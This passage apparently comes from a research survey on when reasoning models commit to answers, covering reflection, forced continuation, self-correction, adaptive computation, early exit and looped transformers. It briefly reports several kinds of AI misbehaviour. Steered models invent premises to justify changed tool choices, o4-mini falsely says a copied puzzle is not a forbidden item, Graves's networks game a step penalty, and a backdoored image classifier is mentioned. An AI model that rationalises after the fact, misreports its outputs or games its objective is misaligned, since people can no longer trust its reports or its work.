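| Numerical answer | 19% | 8–31% |
| Multiple choice | 59% | 50–68% |
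| Search query | 54% | 54–88% |
| Choice of tool | 98% | 87–99% |

In the paper's main results, Qwen3-4B changed its answer on only 32% of questions, after smoothing, and wrote another 760 tokens on average after the last change. The 32% depends heavily on the mix of tasks, which included half as many numerical questions as each of the other kinds.

Some of the difference between multiple-choice and numerical questions may come from lucky first guesses, because a blind guess is right a quarter of the time with four options but almost never when the answer is a number. On three harder sets of questions, including AIME 2026, the models still wrote between 32% and 67% of their reasoning after they last changed their answer.

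The most extreme case is the choice of tool, meaning a program that an agent can call, such as a calendar or a web search. The models nearly always picked the same tool before reasoning as after it. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) reports that a simple probe can predict whether a reasoning model will call a tool, in some cases before the model writes any tokens. Steering changed the decision in 7–79% of cases, depending on the model and the test. When the decision changed, the chain of thought often justified the new one, much as the steered models in Cox and colleagues' experiments invented premises.

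Other studies also find that tool decisions can be detected early. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026), probes predicted tool calls with a correlation of at least 0.4 across much of nearly every model, which is well above chance (0) but far from perfect (1). *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) suggests that an agent's standing instructions give it a tendency to call a tool, which the content of a request can suppress.

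*Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) studied which tool a model picks. In eight models of 4 to 27 billion parameters, steering switched the call to the intended tool for 56–78% of the tool pairs tested. Models were also more likely to make a wrong call when their activations for a request fell about halfway between two tools, so the activations can help predict mistakes.

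Settling on a tool immediately is often sensible. A request for tomorrow's weather hardly requires deliberation if one of the tools is a weather service. But a stable choice isn't necessarily right, since a model that always chose the wrong tool would look just as decided. More thought is most likely to help when it's unclear which of two tools fits a request.

### Difficulty or model family

Boppana and colleagues conclude that how early a model settles on an answer depends on the difficulty of the question, while Scalena and colleagues conclude that the family of models it belongs to matters more.

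Much of the evidence suggests that when a model settles on an answer depends more on the question than on the model. Datta and colleagues found that every model changed its numerical answers far more often than any model changed its choice of tool. Wang and Zhu found that the answer became recoverable after 13% of the chain on the easiest level of maths problems and 63% on the hardest. The results of Cox and colleagues' probes also varied more between tasks than between models.

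But how difficult a question is depends on the model answering it. Boppana and colleagues gave the recall questions to smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. The probe was accurate almost from the start of the full model's chain, but for the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, it started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half. A small model may have to work out an answer that a large model can recall. Most of the other results here come from models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, so they may understate how early the largest current models settle on answers to easy questions.

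Scalena and colleagues' evidence that model family affects when a model settles on an answer is that Gemma 4 and GPT-OSS differed more from each other than Gemma did across sets of questions. But all four sets required maths, logic or hard science, and they had removed the questions each model could answer without reasoning, so their data leave out most of the contrast between recall and reasoning that Boppana and colleagues' conclusion depends on. They also discarded chains in which a different answer began with the same token as the final one. This removed 57% of Gemma's chains on the competition problems but under 1% of GPT-OSS's.

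The two groups also measure different things. A model that settled after a fifth of its chain and immediately stated its answer would have an early boundary, but its reasoning wouldn't be performative. The boundary is also a fraction of the total length, so it depends on how much the model writes after settling. If two models both settle after 200 tokens, but one stops at 300 and the other continues to 1,000, their boundaries fall at 67% and 20%.

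Both conclusions can therefore be true. How hard the question is, given what the model already knows, may largely determine how much reasoning it needs before it settles on an answer, while its training determines how long it continues afterwards. Reporting token counts before and after that point separately, for the same questions, would show how much of the difference between model families comes from how long they keep writing after they settle.

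## What models do after reaching a first answer

A reasoning model usually keeps writing after it reaches an answer. It may check the arithmetic, try a second method, or repeat the same steps. *Reflection* is the part of a chain of thought that follows the first candidate answer. It doesn't always start at the commitment boundary, because a model can write down an answer and later drop it.

### Five kinds of reflection

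In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how often reflection changes an answer. They ran eight reasoning models, with 7 to 685 billion parameters, on five sets of maths problems, which gave 3,427 chains of thought per model. Another language model read each chain and listed every line that gave an answer. People checked 426 of these candidate answers and agreed with 94% of them.

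The researchers then classified each step from one candidate answer to the next.

| Earlier answer | Next answer | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Confirms |
| Wrong | The same wrong answer | Confirms |
| Wrong | Right | Corrects |
| Wrong | A different wrong answer | Changes the answer without fixing it |
| Right | Wrong | Spoils |

Over 90% of the reflection steps confirmed the earlier answer, and for most models fewer than 2% corrected it. These figures make reflection look less useful than it is. Suppose the right answer is 12 and a chain's successive answers are 10, 10, 12, 12 and 12. Only one of the four steps after the first answer is a correction, but it made the final answer right. Many chains also had nothing to correct, since the models' first answers were right 62–89% of the time on average.

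### What a small gain is worth

Reflection took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the models' tokens and raised their average accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The gain varied between sets of problems, for example with the largest model, DeepSeek-R1-0528.

| Problems | First answer right | Final answer right | Tokens of reflection per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 95.2% | 98.4% | 2,194 |
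| Olympiad Bench | 78.4% | 82.6% | 3,100 |
| AMC | 96.4% | 95.8% | 3,267 |
| AIME 2025 | 85.8% | 86.2% | 3,558 |
| AIME 2024 | 89.6% | 90.0% | 3,450 |

On MATH500, the easiest set, reflection removed two-thirds of the errors, cutting the error rate from 4.8% to 1.6%. It used about 69,000 tokens for each additional right answer, which may be worthwhile if an engineer is going to rely on the result but wasteful if someone is only curious. On AIME 2024, reflection used over 800,000 tokens for each additional right answer, and the gain in accuracy was small enough to be due to chance.

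Some of the gain on MATH500 may not be real. If the program that lists candidates includes an intermediate value as an answer, the chain will seem to contain a wrong first answer and a correction. The whole gain is only three points, so even a few such errors would matter.

Kang and colleagues also found that models give more candidate answers on easier problems. DeepSeek-R1-0528 averaged 6.3 on MATH500 and 3.7 on the harder AIME 2024. They conclude that models don't match their reflection to the difficulty of the problem. But checking is most useful on problems where the model can fix its errors, and these may not be the hardest ones. DeepSeek-R1-0528 used more tokens for reflection on AIME than on MATH500, with almost no gain.

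### Corrected and spoiled answers

Reflection improves accuracy only if it corrects more answers than it spoils. If a share $a$ of first answers are right, and reflection corrects a share $r$ of the wrong ones and spoils a share $s$ of the right ones, accuracy changes by

$$(1-a)\,r - a\,s$$

Reflection leaves average accuracy unchanged when $a = r/(r+s)$, where $a$ is the accuracy of the first answers, $r$ is the fraction of wrong answers that reflection corrects, and $s$ is the fraction of right answers that it makes wrong. A model whose first answers are more accurate than this will lose accuracy by reflecting, unless it also changes fewer right answers to wrong ones.

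Two systems gained from reflection. *REIN* (2026) describes one that reviews a draft answer and can withhold it. *Long Listening Thoughts* (2026) describes one that answers questions about audio, though its figures cover only replies in which the model paused to reconsider.

| System | Wrong first answers corrected | Right first answers spoiled | First answers right | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
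| REIN | 82 of 747 (11%) | 22 of 2,454 (0.9%) | 77% | 92% |
| Long Listening Thoughts | 99 of 408 (24%) | 56 of 724 (8%) | 64% | 76% |

The audio model corrected a larger share of its errors, but it also changed more of its right answers to wrong ones, so reflection starts to hurt at a lower initial accuracy. For people answering the base-rate problems about clowns and accountants, this break-even accuracy is lower still, at about 60%.

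Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *FoE*, conclude more pessimistically that a model's first solution is usually its best. They leave out cases where the first and later solutions were both right. In the remaining cases on AIME 2025, Qwen3-8B's later solutions replaced a right first solution with a wrong one 15.5% of the time and corrected a wrong first solution 5.4% of the time. Yet Kang and colleagues found that reflection raised the same model's accuracy on the same competition from 67.9% to 70.8%.

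The two groups may be counting different things. Kang and colleagues compare the first answer with the final one, whereas Jiang and colleagues judge the later solutions, some of which the model may have rejected before it finished. Jiang and colleagues also leave out cases where both the first and later solutions were right, so their figures can't show how often a model abandons a right first solution for a wrong one.

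Jiang and colleagues also inserted warnings that Qwen3-8B had made an error early in its reasoning. While the model was working on its first solution, it corrected the error 67% of the time. During later solutions, it did so only about 5% of the time. In 64% of those later cases it changed the wording but kept the faulty logic, and in the rest it changed nothing.

A false correction can be more persuasive if it supplies a new answer. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already reached the right answer. At 90 points in its reasoning, the researchers inserted a sentence saying that it had made an error and that the correct answer was a different, wrong one. When forced to answer immediately afterwards, the model gave the planted answer 64% of the time. Without the inserted sentence, it lost a right answer by continuing to reason only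 1–4% of the time, depending on the measure.

After reaching a right answer, a model may abandon it or take too long to confirm it. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) calls these *harmful* and *verbose* overthinking, respectively, and finds that methods that shorten a model's reasoning don't consistently make it less likely to abandon a right answer.

### Training on longer reflections

Models that reflect more tend to be more accurate, which is puzzling if reflection seldom changes the answer. Kang and colleagues tested one explanation by training two small models, Llama3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on examples with different amounts of reflection.

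One study built six training sets from reasoning chains that reached the right answer more than six times. It cut the chains at the first candidate answer for one set, at the second for the next, and so on up to the sixth, and the original model wrote a final reply from each cut. All the sets contained only right answers. Because each set was 28 million tokens long, the one with the least reflection held 6,754 problems and the one with the most held 3,405.

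Models trained on the set with the most reflection were 4.05 percentage points more accurate than those trained on the set with the least, even though they had seen half as many problems. More accurate first answers accounted for 3.75 points of the gain, and better correction of wrong first answers for only 0.3. These models took no longer to reach a first answer, but then wrote about 5,600 more tokens of reflection.

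Those figures come from training on chains written by Qwen3-8B. With chains from DeepSeek-R1, the total gain was similar, at 3.8 points, but 1.15 of those points came from correction. So models can learn something about correction from such examples, though they learn more about getting the answer right the first time. Kang and colleagues suggest, but didn't test directly, that long reflections show a model several ways to solve the same problem.

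Training on examples of successful correction didn't teach the models to correct themselves either. The researchers built five more training sets, in which between 0% and 100% of the reasoning chains changed a wrong answer to a right one. Whatever the mix, the trained models followed a wrong answer with a right one only about 5% of the time for Llama and 4% for Qwen. Two models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards right final answers, also improved almost entirely because their first answers got better.

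### When a first guess prolongs reflection

An early guess can also make a model deliberate for too long. In *The First Impression Problem*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that a model forms a guess as soon as it reads a question, and that if its reasoning leads to a different answer, it keeps rechecking that answer. For example, DeepSeek-R1 tends to guess that "strawberry" contains two r's, so when it counts three, it rechecks the count.

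To measure these guesses, the researchers made models answer each question 64 times without reasoning first, varying the wording. For numerical questions, they averaged the distance between each guess and the answer the model reached by reasoning. If 48 guesses were 2, 16 were 3, and the reasoned answer was 3, the average distance would be 0.75. For multiple-choice questions, they used the share of guesses that differed from the reasoned answer.

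In tests of three models on letter counting, logic puzzles and competition maths, reasoning chains were 21–43% longer for the half of each question set with more conflict.

On the letter-counting and logic questions, the models took about equally long to reach a first answer whether or not it conflicted with their guesses, and the extra text came afterwards. This is evidence against the explanation that harder questions produced both worse guesses and longer chains. The evidence from competition maths is weaker because each year's set had only 30 problems. The guesses there were also almost never right, so the distance may partly reflect how large the correct answer was.

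Dang and colleagues then tried two interventions on a model with 14 billion parameters. First, they deleted the question as soon as the model reached an answer, leaving it only its own working. This shortened the text after the first answer by 31–53%. Accuracy fell by about half a point on letter counting and rose on the harder tasks, partly because the model got stuck repeating itself less often. On AIME 2025, it solved 14 problems instead of 11. But a model also needs the question to check its answer properly, so deleting it might shorten reflection even if the model had not already reached an answer.

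The second intervention is more convincing. The researchers planted guesses by training the model on statements about how many times a letter appears in a word, then asked it about the same words. As a control, they trained it on statements about other words.

| Planted guess | Tokens, control | Tokens, planted | Accuracy, control | Accuracy, planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 356 | 455 | 89.5% | 83.4% |
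| Right | 601 | 412 | 67.0% | 76.6% |

Wrong guesses made the reasoning 28% longer and lowered accuracy by six points. Right guesses made the reasoning 31% shorter.

This resembles De Neys's suggestion that people think longer when two intuitions compete. It also makes it harder to treat backtracking as a sign of uncertainty, since a model may reconsider sound reasoning only because it conflicts with a bad guess.

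### Forcing a model to continue

If reflection helps, preventing a model from stopping may improve its answers. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 examples of reasoning. Whenever the model generated the marker that ends its reasoning, they replaced it with the word "Wait". In one case, the model first counted two r's in "raspberry", but after "Wait" it reread the question and counted three.

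Stopping the model from finishing raised its accuracy on AIME 2024 from 50% to 57%. The competition has 30 problems, so the model solved two more, which is weak evidence on its own. The gains levelled off by the sixth interruption, and too many interruptions could send the model into repetitive loops.

The added word seemed to matter more than the added length. When the researchers made the model continue twice without adding a word, its accuracy on AIME didn't change, and its accuracy on graduate-level science questions fell from 57.6% to 55.1%. Adding either "Wait" or "Hmm" raised accuracy on the science questions to 59.6%.

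Forcing a model to keep reasoning for much longer can make it less accurate. In one test from *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025), accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as the average reasoning length grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at almost 16,000.

This is better evidence of harm than the common finding that a model's longest chains are often wrong. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that accuracy generally rises and then falls as chains get longer. But Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that their model wrote longer chains when it had already made a mistake and was backtracking. If so, the error caused the extra length, rather than the other way around.

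A more recent model gained little from being made to continue. In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3.5-4B with a limit of about 4,000 tokens per answer. They later raised the limit to about 64,000 and added "Wait" up to four times. The model wrote around 2,600 more tokens per question. Its accuracy didn't change on competition maths, and rose by 2.7 points on science questions and 5 points on coding.

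With the same higher limit, the original model scored about 30 points more than the trained one on competition maths. If the trained model had only learned to stop too soon, "Wait" should have recovered some of that difference. Zavidnyi and colleagues conclude that training had compressed the reasoning that leads to the answer, and that reflection afterwards couldn't replace it.

### A blind spot for its own mistakes

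A model may know enough to correct an error but not do so because the error is its own. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested this by putting the same mistake in two places. In one version, the user says that 1 + 1 is 3. In the other, the researcher writes "The answer is 3" into the model's own reply and lets the model continue. The *self-correction blind spot* is

$$1 - \frac{P(\text{right final answer} \mid \text{error in the model's reply})}{P(\text{right final answer} \mid \text{error in the user's message})}$$

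If a model recovers from 80% of errors made by the user but 20% of the same errors in its own reply, its blind spot is 75%, the relative drop in its recovery rate. The average blind spot across 14 non-reasoning models was 64.5%.

Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89% on average. With thinking mode off, Qwen3-32B reached the right answer after 4.5% of the errors in its own replies. Adding "Wait" raised this to 79%, close to the 89% it achieved with thinking on. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, probably because they had learned to write words like "Wait" themselves.

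Tsui traces the problem to training examples. In the ordinary instruction datasets Tsui examined, the typical example contains no words such as "wait" or "however". The typical example contains 30 such words in one large collection of reasoning chains and 170 in another. Training a small Llama model on 5,306 examples from one of these collections reduced its blind spot by 76%.

The size of the blind spot doesn't show how many ordinary mistakes a model could fix, because the errors Tsui inserted were often trivial. When errors that models had really made and left uncorrected were presented as the user's, the models caught only 4.3–10.8% of them. Kumaran and colleagues' results would suggest presenting a model's answer as someone else's, but this may help with only a small share of real errors.

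The comparison changes where the error appears as well as whose it is. An error in the user's message comes before the model starts a new reply, but an error in the model's own reply may come at the end of what looks like a finished answer, so the model may stop there. Tsui acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the effect of the error's source from the effect of its position.

### Making the same mistake again

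Maths problems have one right answer, so a model can check its result by solving the problem again, but other tasks offer no such check. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, to write puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem. Each puzzle had to have a tempting wrong answer and couldn't copy a published test item. When a puzzle failed, the model had to explain why, write itself advice and try again.

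The share of valid puzzles rose from 23% to 44%. It couldn't have fallen, because puzzles that passed the first time still counted. Trying again without advice worked about as well as two of the three kinds of advice, and the third was only slightly better. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from having another attempt.

When a second attempt also failed, it failed in the same way 85% of the time. That is only modestly above the roughly 75% expected by chance, since a few kinds of failure were common throughout. In one striking case, OpenAI's o4-mini produced a well-known puzzle about lily pads, along with a false statement that it wasn't one of the forbidden test items. After reflecting, the model produced the same puzzle again.

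Stronger models can correct themselves well when they have a reliable way to check their answers. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) gave models a tool that tests whether the web links they cite work. In GPT-5.1's final answers, 0.6% of the links were dead, about the same as for Claude and Gemini. The smaller GPT-5-nano used the same tool but kept proposing links that had already failed. In its final answers, 7.5% of the links were dead, and some invented links remained after as many as 14 rounds of correction.

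Without such a check, a stronger model may correct a smaller share of its own errors than a weaker one. Li found this in a 2026 study and attributed it to stronger models making deeper errors, according to *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026). A low correction rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model reflects poorly, since a strong model may already have avoided the mistakes that are easiest to fix.

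## Models that learn how much to compute

An ordinary neural network does the same amount of work on every input. Since the 2010s, researchers have built networks that can stop early on easy inputs and keep going on hard ones. The first of these varied only the number of internal steps they took before each output, and wrote no chain of thought. Today's reasoning models involve a similar choice, made before they write anything, about whether to reason at all and for how long.

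### Adding up to one

Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, worked with recurrent networks, which apply the same computation repeatedly and carry an internal state from one step to the next. Such a network normally takes one step per input. Graves let it take several, and added a *halting unit* that produces a number between 0 and 1 at each step. The network adds these numbers up and stops at the first step $N$ where

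$$h_1 + h_2 + \dots + h_N \ge 1 - \varepsilon$$

with ε set to 0.01, so that a single large halting value can end the computation after one step. The output is a weighted average of the outputs from all the steps. Each step's weight is its halting value, except that the last step gets the *remainder* $R$, which is whatever is needed to bring the weights to exactly 1.

Suppose the network has to determine whether a list contains an odd number of ones, and its halting values are 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5.

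| Step | Halting value | Running sum | Weight | Output (probability of "odd") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The sum passes 0.99 at the fourth step, so the network stops there. The remainder is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, and the weighted average of the outputs is 0.73.

Without a reason to stop, a network would learn to compute for as long as possible. Graves therefore trained it to minimise

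$$\text{prediction error} + \tau\,(N + R)$$

where τ is the price of a step. In the example, $N + R$ is 4.2. If training raised the first halting value to 0.3, the sum would reach 1 at the third step and the cost would fall to 3 + 0.4 = 3.4. The network learns to do this only when the saving outweighs any loss of accuracy.

Graves also tried penalizing the expected number of steps, but the networks learned to keep that number low without computing less. They gave nearly all the weight to the first step, then kept computing and made the last step's output large enough to dominate the weighted average.

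On the odd-or-even task with 64-element lists, a network limited to one step was wrong almost 40% of the time, barely better than guessing. Networks with adaptive steps averaged below 5% error when the penalty for extra steps was small enough, and the more successful ones took more steps when the list contained more ones. On sorting, adaptive steps cut the error rate from about 12% to 6% but used roughly nine times as much computation.

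The network's predictions of the next character in Wikipedia text improved very little. The network did spend extra steps at the spaces between words, but not on random strings such as ID numbers, where more computation can't help. This matches the earlier result that it is best to answer nearly hopeless questions quickly.

The main weakness was that the networks' behaviour depended heavily on the time penalty τ, and Graves had no principled way to set it unless someone could measure errors and computing time in the same units, such as money.

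### A probability of stopping at each step

An average of several answers is a strange kind of commitment. In the example, the network's last output was 0.9, but the half-finished outputs before it pulled the answer down to 0.73. Banino, Balaguer and Blundell (2021), in *PonderNet*, instead have the network stop at one step and give that step's answer. They treat the halting value $\lambda_n$ as the probability of stopping at step $n$ if the network hasn't stopped already. The overall probability of stopping there is

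$$p_n = \lambda_n \prod_{j=1}^{n-1}(1 - \lambda_j)$$

With the same four values, the network stops at the first step 10% of the time, at the second 0.9 × 0.3 = 27%, at the third 25% and at the fourth 19%. It continues past the fourth step the remaining 19% of the time. Training weights the error at each step by the probability of stopping there.

Instead of penalising steps directly, PonderNet penalises the network during training for straying too far from a preset distribution of stopping times. This also encourages the network to try different numbers of steps. The preset distribution was easier to choose than the size of Graves's step penalty. On the odd-or-even task, a network that started with an expected average of ten steps settled on about three. Only a preset average of about one step made the task impossible to learn.

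In a harder test, Banino and colleagues trained networks on lists with up to 48 ones and minus ones and tested them on lists with 49 to 96. PonderNet increased its steps from about three to five and was almost always right, while Graves's method did no better than guessing.

### Leaving at an early layer

Most language models are transformers, which process each token through a stack of layers. A program can turn the activations after any layer into a guess at the next token, so a model could skip the remaining layers once the guess looks good enough. This is a form of *early exit*, stopping a computation before its normal end because the answer seems ready.

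*Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (Schuster, Fisch and colleagues, 2022) describes such a system, CALM, built on a model that writes text using eight of these layers. One of its confidence measures is the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens. Suppose that after the second layer "York" has a probability of 0.93 and the next candidate has 0.02. The gap is 0.91, so with a threshold of 0.9 the model writes "York" and skips the remaining six layers.

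A threshold may work well on sample texts by luck, especially if researchers tried many thresholds and kept the best. CALM's calibration guards against this. The user chooses how much the output may differ from the full model's. The calibration then starts from the strictest threshold and lowers it in small steps, running a statistical test on sample texts at each step. It stops at the first threshold that fails and keeps the last one that passed. With at least 95% probability, that threshold will keep the average difference on new texts of the same kind within the chosen limit.

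CALM made the model up to about three times faster at tasks such as summarising and translating. An ideal rule, which stopped at the first layer whose prediction matched the last layer's, would have needed only about 1.5 layers per token for summaries, with almost no loss of quality. Most words in a summary are easy to predict from the ones before them.

The guarantee is defined relative to the full model. Users can ask for output close to the full model's text, or for output that scores not much worse than the full model's against a human reference. Neither version counts it as an advantage when an early answer is better than the full model's.

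### When later layers spoil an answer

A network's early answers are sometimes better than its final one. Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018), in *Shallow-Deep Networks*, attached six small classifiers to intermediate layers of image-recognition networks to see how each network's answer developed. One network correctly sorted 58.6% of images into 200 categories. For about another 16% of images, at least one of the six classifiers had the right label but the final layer did not. Across the networks they tested, such cases made up as much as half of all errors.

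That overstates how easily the loss can be recovered, because six classifiers have six chances to be right and nobody knows in advance which one to believe. The best single intermediate classifier scored 59.3%, less than a point above the full network. Stopping at the first confident classifier gave at most 60.4%. The network's confidence averaged only about 0.3 for right answers that later layers changed to wrong ones, compared with 0.6 for other right answers, so these images usually fell below the confidence threshold and continued to the later layers.

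Stopping early helped much more against sabotage. Kaya and colleagues tested a network that an attacker had trained to label any image with a small white square in the corner as a dog. The full network labeled only 12% of such images correctly, but with early exits it labeled 84% correctly, because the sabotage took effect mainly in the last layers.

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, found something similar in language models. They showed models examples with the wrong labels, such as a vegetable with the label "sport", and then asked for the label of a new item. Here are the average results over 14 tasks for one of the models, GPT-J:

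| Labels in the examples | Accuracy, all layers | Accuracy, stopping after layer 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 37.4% | 47.7% |
| Right | 65.5% | 64.0% |

The later layers contain components that attend to the examples and copy their labels. This helps slightly when the labels are right and does a lot of harm when they are wrong. Stopping early helped when the labels were consistently odd, though a model arguably should follow such labels, since the user may want that. It also helped when the labels were random and there was no pattern to follow.

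More computation therefore isn't always better, even when there is no need to save time or compute. Extra layers, like extra reflection, correct some answers and spoil others, and whether they help overall depends on what the later computation draws on. On ordinary inputs, accuracy still tends to rise with depth, so stopping every computation early would be a mistake.

### Looped language models

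A looped language model sends each token through the same block of layers several times, so it can do more computation without writing more text or having more parameters. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) describes Huginn, a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters. It has eight layers and repeats the middle four. With 32 repeats, a token passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. The researchers varied the number of repeats at random during training, so that users could choose it later. School maths problems benefited from more repeats than simple science questions did.

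*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Ouro, a model with up to four loops and a learned *exit gate*. The gate works like PonderNet's halting value, but the model stops when the cumulative probability of stopping passes a threshold, rather than at random. With gate values of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4, the cumulative probability is 10%, 37% and 62% after successive loops, so a threshold of 50% ends the computation after the third loop.

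Training such a gate is difficult because, as *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (2026) points out, the gate also determines which depths get trained. In Ouro, later loops predict better at first, so the gate gives them more probability. They then get more training and improve further, until the model always uses every loop. Zhu and colleagues prevent this by rewarding the gate for spreading its probability over different loops. PonderNet's own safeguard doesn't always work. In *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026), a PonderNet-type gate trained on binary addition often put nearly all its probability on one stopping point.

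In a second stage, Zhu and colleagues freeze the rest of the model and train only the gate to continue if the latest loop reduced the prediction error by more than a small amount. This is close to the rule that a model should keep thinking while the expected benefit justifies the extra computation, but it uses the last loop's improvement to estimate the next one's. The gate could therefore stop too soon on a calculation that makes no visible progress until its final step.

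Evidence on how much the loops matter is mixed. *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* (Pagadala, 2026) reports that Olszowiec and colleagues studied eight looped models and found that, in most of them, a large majority of tokens settled on their final prediction in the first loop. They also found that Ouro's gate stopped several loops after predictions had settled. Yet *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free* (2026) reports that answers from the first loop alone score 4 to 24 percentage points lower than answers from the last. These findings can both be true if most tokens are easy and the rest determine whether the answer is right.

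Running a model for more loops than it was trained for can make it worse. In *Loopback Transformer* (2026), increasing the number of loops to eight raised loss, a measure of prediction error, by 0.454 in a small conventional model but by only 0.060 in a redesigned one. *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse* (2026) notes that falling accuracy can have different causes. The model may never have computed the answer, may have computed it and lost it, or may have kept it in a form that later loops can't use. Stopping earlier would recover the answer only if the model had it at some point.

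Early exit also saves less in practice than in theory. Pagadala notes that Ouro's released code runs all four loops before choosing which loop's output to use, so it saves no computation. *Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (2026) describes a system for tokens that need different numbers of loops. For both Ouro and Huginn, varying the depth by token gave better accuracy on school maths problems than any fixed depth with the same average.

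Which stopping signal works best depends on how researchers set its threshold. Pagadala compared Ouro's gate with a probe trained to predict whether the answer would still change, allowing each to lose at most one percentage point of accuracy. The gate saved more computation when the threshold only had to meet that limit on the development questions, but the probe saved more when the threshold also had to leave a margin for sampling error. The probe had no clear advantage over checking how much the answer probabilities had moved since the previous loop. On one set of questions unlike those used to choose the thresholds, the probe lost 3.3 points of accuracy.

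### Choosing whether to reason at all

A reasoning model saves the most computation by not writing a chain of thought. Developers can use reinforcement learning to teach a model when to skip it. In a simple version, the model answers each training question several times, sometimes directly and sometimes after reasoning. It gets one point for a right answer and a small bonus, say 0.1, for answering directly. Training then makes the higher-scoring choice more likely on similar questions.

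Suppose the model gets an easy question right 95% of the time directly and 98% of the time with reasoning. With the bonus, answering directly earns 1.05 points on average and reasoning earns 0.98, so the model learns to skip the reasoning. On a hard question, where the figures are 30% and 80%, answering directly earns 0.40 and reasoning earns 0.80, so it learns to reason. Reasoning earns more only if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than ten percentage points. The developers must also make the model try both options, since a model that always reasons can't learn which questions it could have answered directly.

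Tan, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Zero-Step Thinking*, argue that this choice is harder than deciding when to stop partway. It has to be made from the question alone, without the partial solution that is available after a few hundred words. A probe may be able to predict the model's answer from the question, as Cox and colleagues found, but the prediction doesn't show whether reasoning would change that answer.

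Tan and colleagues tested three models from 2025 without training them to choose how much to compute. To make a model skip its reasoning, they filled its reasoning space with a stock sentence, such as "Okay, I think I have finished thinking." The table compares this method with normal reasoning for two of the models.

| Model size and questions | Accuracy, reasoning | Accuracy, skipping | Tokens, reasoning | Tokens, skipping |
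|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, school maths | 92.3% | 87.6% | 1,687 | 268 |
| 7 billion, hard science | 47.5% | 19.2% | 8,447 | 688 |
| 32 billion, school maths | 95.8% | 95.9% | 1,453 | 1,280 |
| 32 billion, hard science | 62.1% | 62.6% | 6,690 | 6,576 |

Skipping the reasoning made the smaller model's output much shorter, but also much less accurate on the science questions. The larger model's output got hardly any shorter, probably because it often started reasoning again in its answer. When a model does this, choosing well when to skip makes little difference.

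The researchers then took six methods for stopping reasoning partway and applied them before it began. In one, they asked a model whether the reasoning so far was enough. The model had only the stock sentence to go on, so it always continued. In another, they asked the 7-billion-parameter model how confident it was. It skipped the reasoning on 55% of the science questions, and accuracy fell to 29.3%. Methods that used the model's activations or answer probabilities did better. On the science questions, the best of these kept accuracy at 48.0% with about a fifth fewer tokens.

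But Tan and colleagues picked the thresholds for the better methods by hand, after seeing the results, and the best threshold varied unpredictably between tasks and models. They also didn't test the same methods partway through the reasoning. Their results show that choosing in advance is hard, but the claim that it is harder than stopping midway rests mainly on the argument about missing information.

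### Effort settings and deadlines

Some developers leave the choice to the user. Tan and colleagues report that Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 each have a reasoning mode and a direct mode, using the same method of filling in the reasoning beforehand. OpenAI's gpt-oss models have low, medium and high effort settings, with medium as the default. These settings don't specify a length, so the model still determines when to stop.

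Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, tested how reasoning-effort settings affect accuracy when time is short. They ran two gpt-oss models on the same multiple-choice questions at low, medium and high effort. Whenever a low- or medium-effort run finished, they cut off the high-effort run at the same length and forced an answer. The lower-effort answers were 14.5 to 26.3 percentage points more accurate than the forced ones.

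This could mean that lower effort makes each step of reasoning more useful, or only that the model finishes sooner. Carlon and colleagues stopped every run at 512 tokens to separate these explanations. Most of the advantage came from questions where the lower-effort run had finished and the high-effort run had not. The difference was small and inconsistent where both were still reasoning. High effort could still be more accurate if the model had time to finish. Lower effort suits a user with a tight deadline, but it may reduce accuracy for a user without one.

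Telling a model its token limit was less useful than asking it to be concise and give a usable answer early. When the researchers gave Qwen3-14B limits ranging from 512 to 16,384 tokens, its typical reasoning length on science questions rose only from about 3,700 to 3,900 tokens. Asking for a concise, early answer raised accuracy at 512 tokens from 59.7% to 63.5% on one set of questions. Part of the gain appeared even when neither run had finished, so the instruction seems to have changed the reasoning as well as shortened it. At 2,048 tokens, the benefit was no longer clear.

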